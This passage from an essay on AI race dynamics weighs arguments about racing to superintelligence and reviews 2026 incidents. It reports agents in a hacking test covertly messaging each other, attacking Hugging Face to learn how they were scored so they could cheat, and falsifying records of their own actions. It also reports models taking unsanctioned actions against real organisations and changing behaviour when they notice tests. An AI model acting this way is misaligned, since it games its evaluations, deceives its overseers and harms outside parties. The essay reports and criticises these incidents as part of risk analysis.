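Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thinks a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to use its lead this way. They see little sign that the Trump administration would.

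### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman go further, and try to show that the case for racing defeats itself. They take two premises from people who want to race:

1. The first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage.
2. Governments understand this and put their own survival first.

If both are true, a rival has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The leader could escape this danger only in three cases. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then there is nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, which Katzke and Futerman consider very unlikely for an effort of this size. Or the rival might think it could win, but then the race is so close that neither side has time for safety.

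The premises also imply that losing control would be more dangerous. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army. To gain such an advantage before others could respond, it would have to improve so fast that its developers would have little time to test it. Even if it obeyed, the few people who commanded it could overpower the rest of their country, which is a problem for the argument that racing protects democracy.

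The first premise is doubtful, because American leads in AI have been short and a nuclear power is very hard to disarm. But Katzke and Futerman do not need it to be true, because if it is false, there is much less reason to race to superintelligence. Their argument is aimed only at people who believe the premise, and it does not apply to a government that wants to sell more chips or keep a general lead in technology.

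The second premise is weaker than it looks. Trump has called AI risks a hoax. A government this poorly informed is less likely to start a war by bombing a rival's data centres, but it is also less likely to notice when its own project becomes dangerous, which makes an accident more likely.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that rivals face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Suppose a country that races alone gets 2 and the one it leaves behind gets nothing. Each should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above 11%. Even mediocre inspections could provide that much confidence. If racing alone were worth 9, the threshold would rise to 50%. If it were worth 12, each country would do better to race even if it were certain the other would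 hold back.

The answer therefore depends on what a lone winner can expect, and so on whether it would control what it had built. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build it. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, so a real fear of losing control does not stop a race unless someone can also check on the rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

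### What present systems have done

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and it meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages and about 700 then joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test so they could cheat on it.

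Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications. METR had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the material and says they are often unreliable, so smaller figures such as this one are approximate.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" and says the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". By the strict definition, this was not a loss of control, because OpenAI stopped the agents and locked away the model mainly responsible. But OpenAI's alarm did not go off until eight days after the attack began, and by then agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research computers. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents leaving each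 other messages, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know about this.

Anthropic has had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. An outside firm had told the models that they were in a simulation, then connected them to the internet by mistake. These four cases are weaker evidence that the models had bad aims, but they show how easily people can misjudge whether a model is contained.

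Anthropic still considers the danger small. In April 2026 it rated the overall risk from its Mythos Preview model as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and admitted to errors in training and monitoring that would be unacceptable with more capable models. By September it had raised its rating for catastrophic harm from very low to low, because the incidents had made it less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways the company could be wrong, such as that models may have hidden abilities or may change suddenly as they grow.

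Outsiders can check these ratings only in part. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied on the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. Models are also getting better at noticing tests. Anthropic found that this awareness affected Mythos 5.2's behavior in 43% of audited conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to cheema's LessWrong essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The company said little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. A low rating is reasonable for today's models, which people can still stop, but it is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence.

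### Is a careful leader enough?

Many people in the leading companies would reply that someone is going to build powerful AI, and that a careful developer should build it before a careless one does. The incidents give this view some support. OpenAI let outsiders investigate and Anthropic searched its own records, and a company that cared less might have done neither.

But a careful leader does not remove the risk from a careless follower. Suppose the leader has a 5% chance of losing control of a superintelligence and the follower, arriving a few months later, has a 20% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 24%. Coming first helps only if the leader can use its system to protect everyone from the follower's, or can stop the follower. Supporters of a lasting lead have never properly explained this step.

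If the leader instead gave the follower its safety methods, and these cut the follower's risk to 5% as well, the combined chance would fall to about 10%. Rendall and colleagues recommend such sharing because no government wants its rival to lose control. However, some safety methods also make models more capable. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a country has a direct interest in how careful its rival is.

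### Winning without control

Governments' definitions of winning in AI nearly all assume that the winner will control what it has built. The table drops that assumption.

| What counts as winning | If the winner cannot control its AI |
|---|---|
| Reaching AGI first | The winner faces the danger first, and owns a system that does not obey it |
| Supplying 80% of the world's AI | The same fault reaches most of the world's users |
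| Adopting new models fastest in the armed forces | Faulty models reach the armed forces before anyone has studied them properly |
| Being "number one" | The most capable system is also the hardest to stop |
| Using AI throughout the economy by 2030 | More services fail or fall into the system's hands |
| Self-reliance in chips and software | The country is safe from a foreign embargo but not from its own AI or anyone else's |

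Loss of control threatens China's adoption targets least, because a country can meet them with modest systems that people know how to switch off. The threat is greatest to the goal of reaching AGI first, because the capabilities that would make AGI valuable to its owner would also let it do the most harm if it stopped following orders.

A government could make control part of winning, and claim victory only when independent testers were satisfied that its systems would stay within their instructions. It would then have to wait for better tests, because the newest models can often detect when they are being tested.
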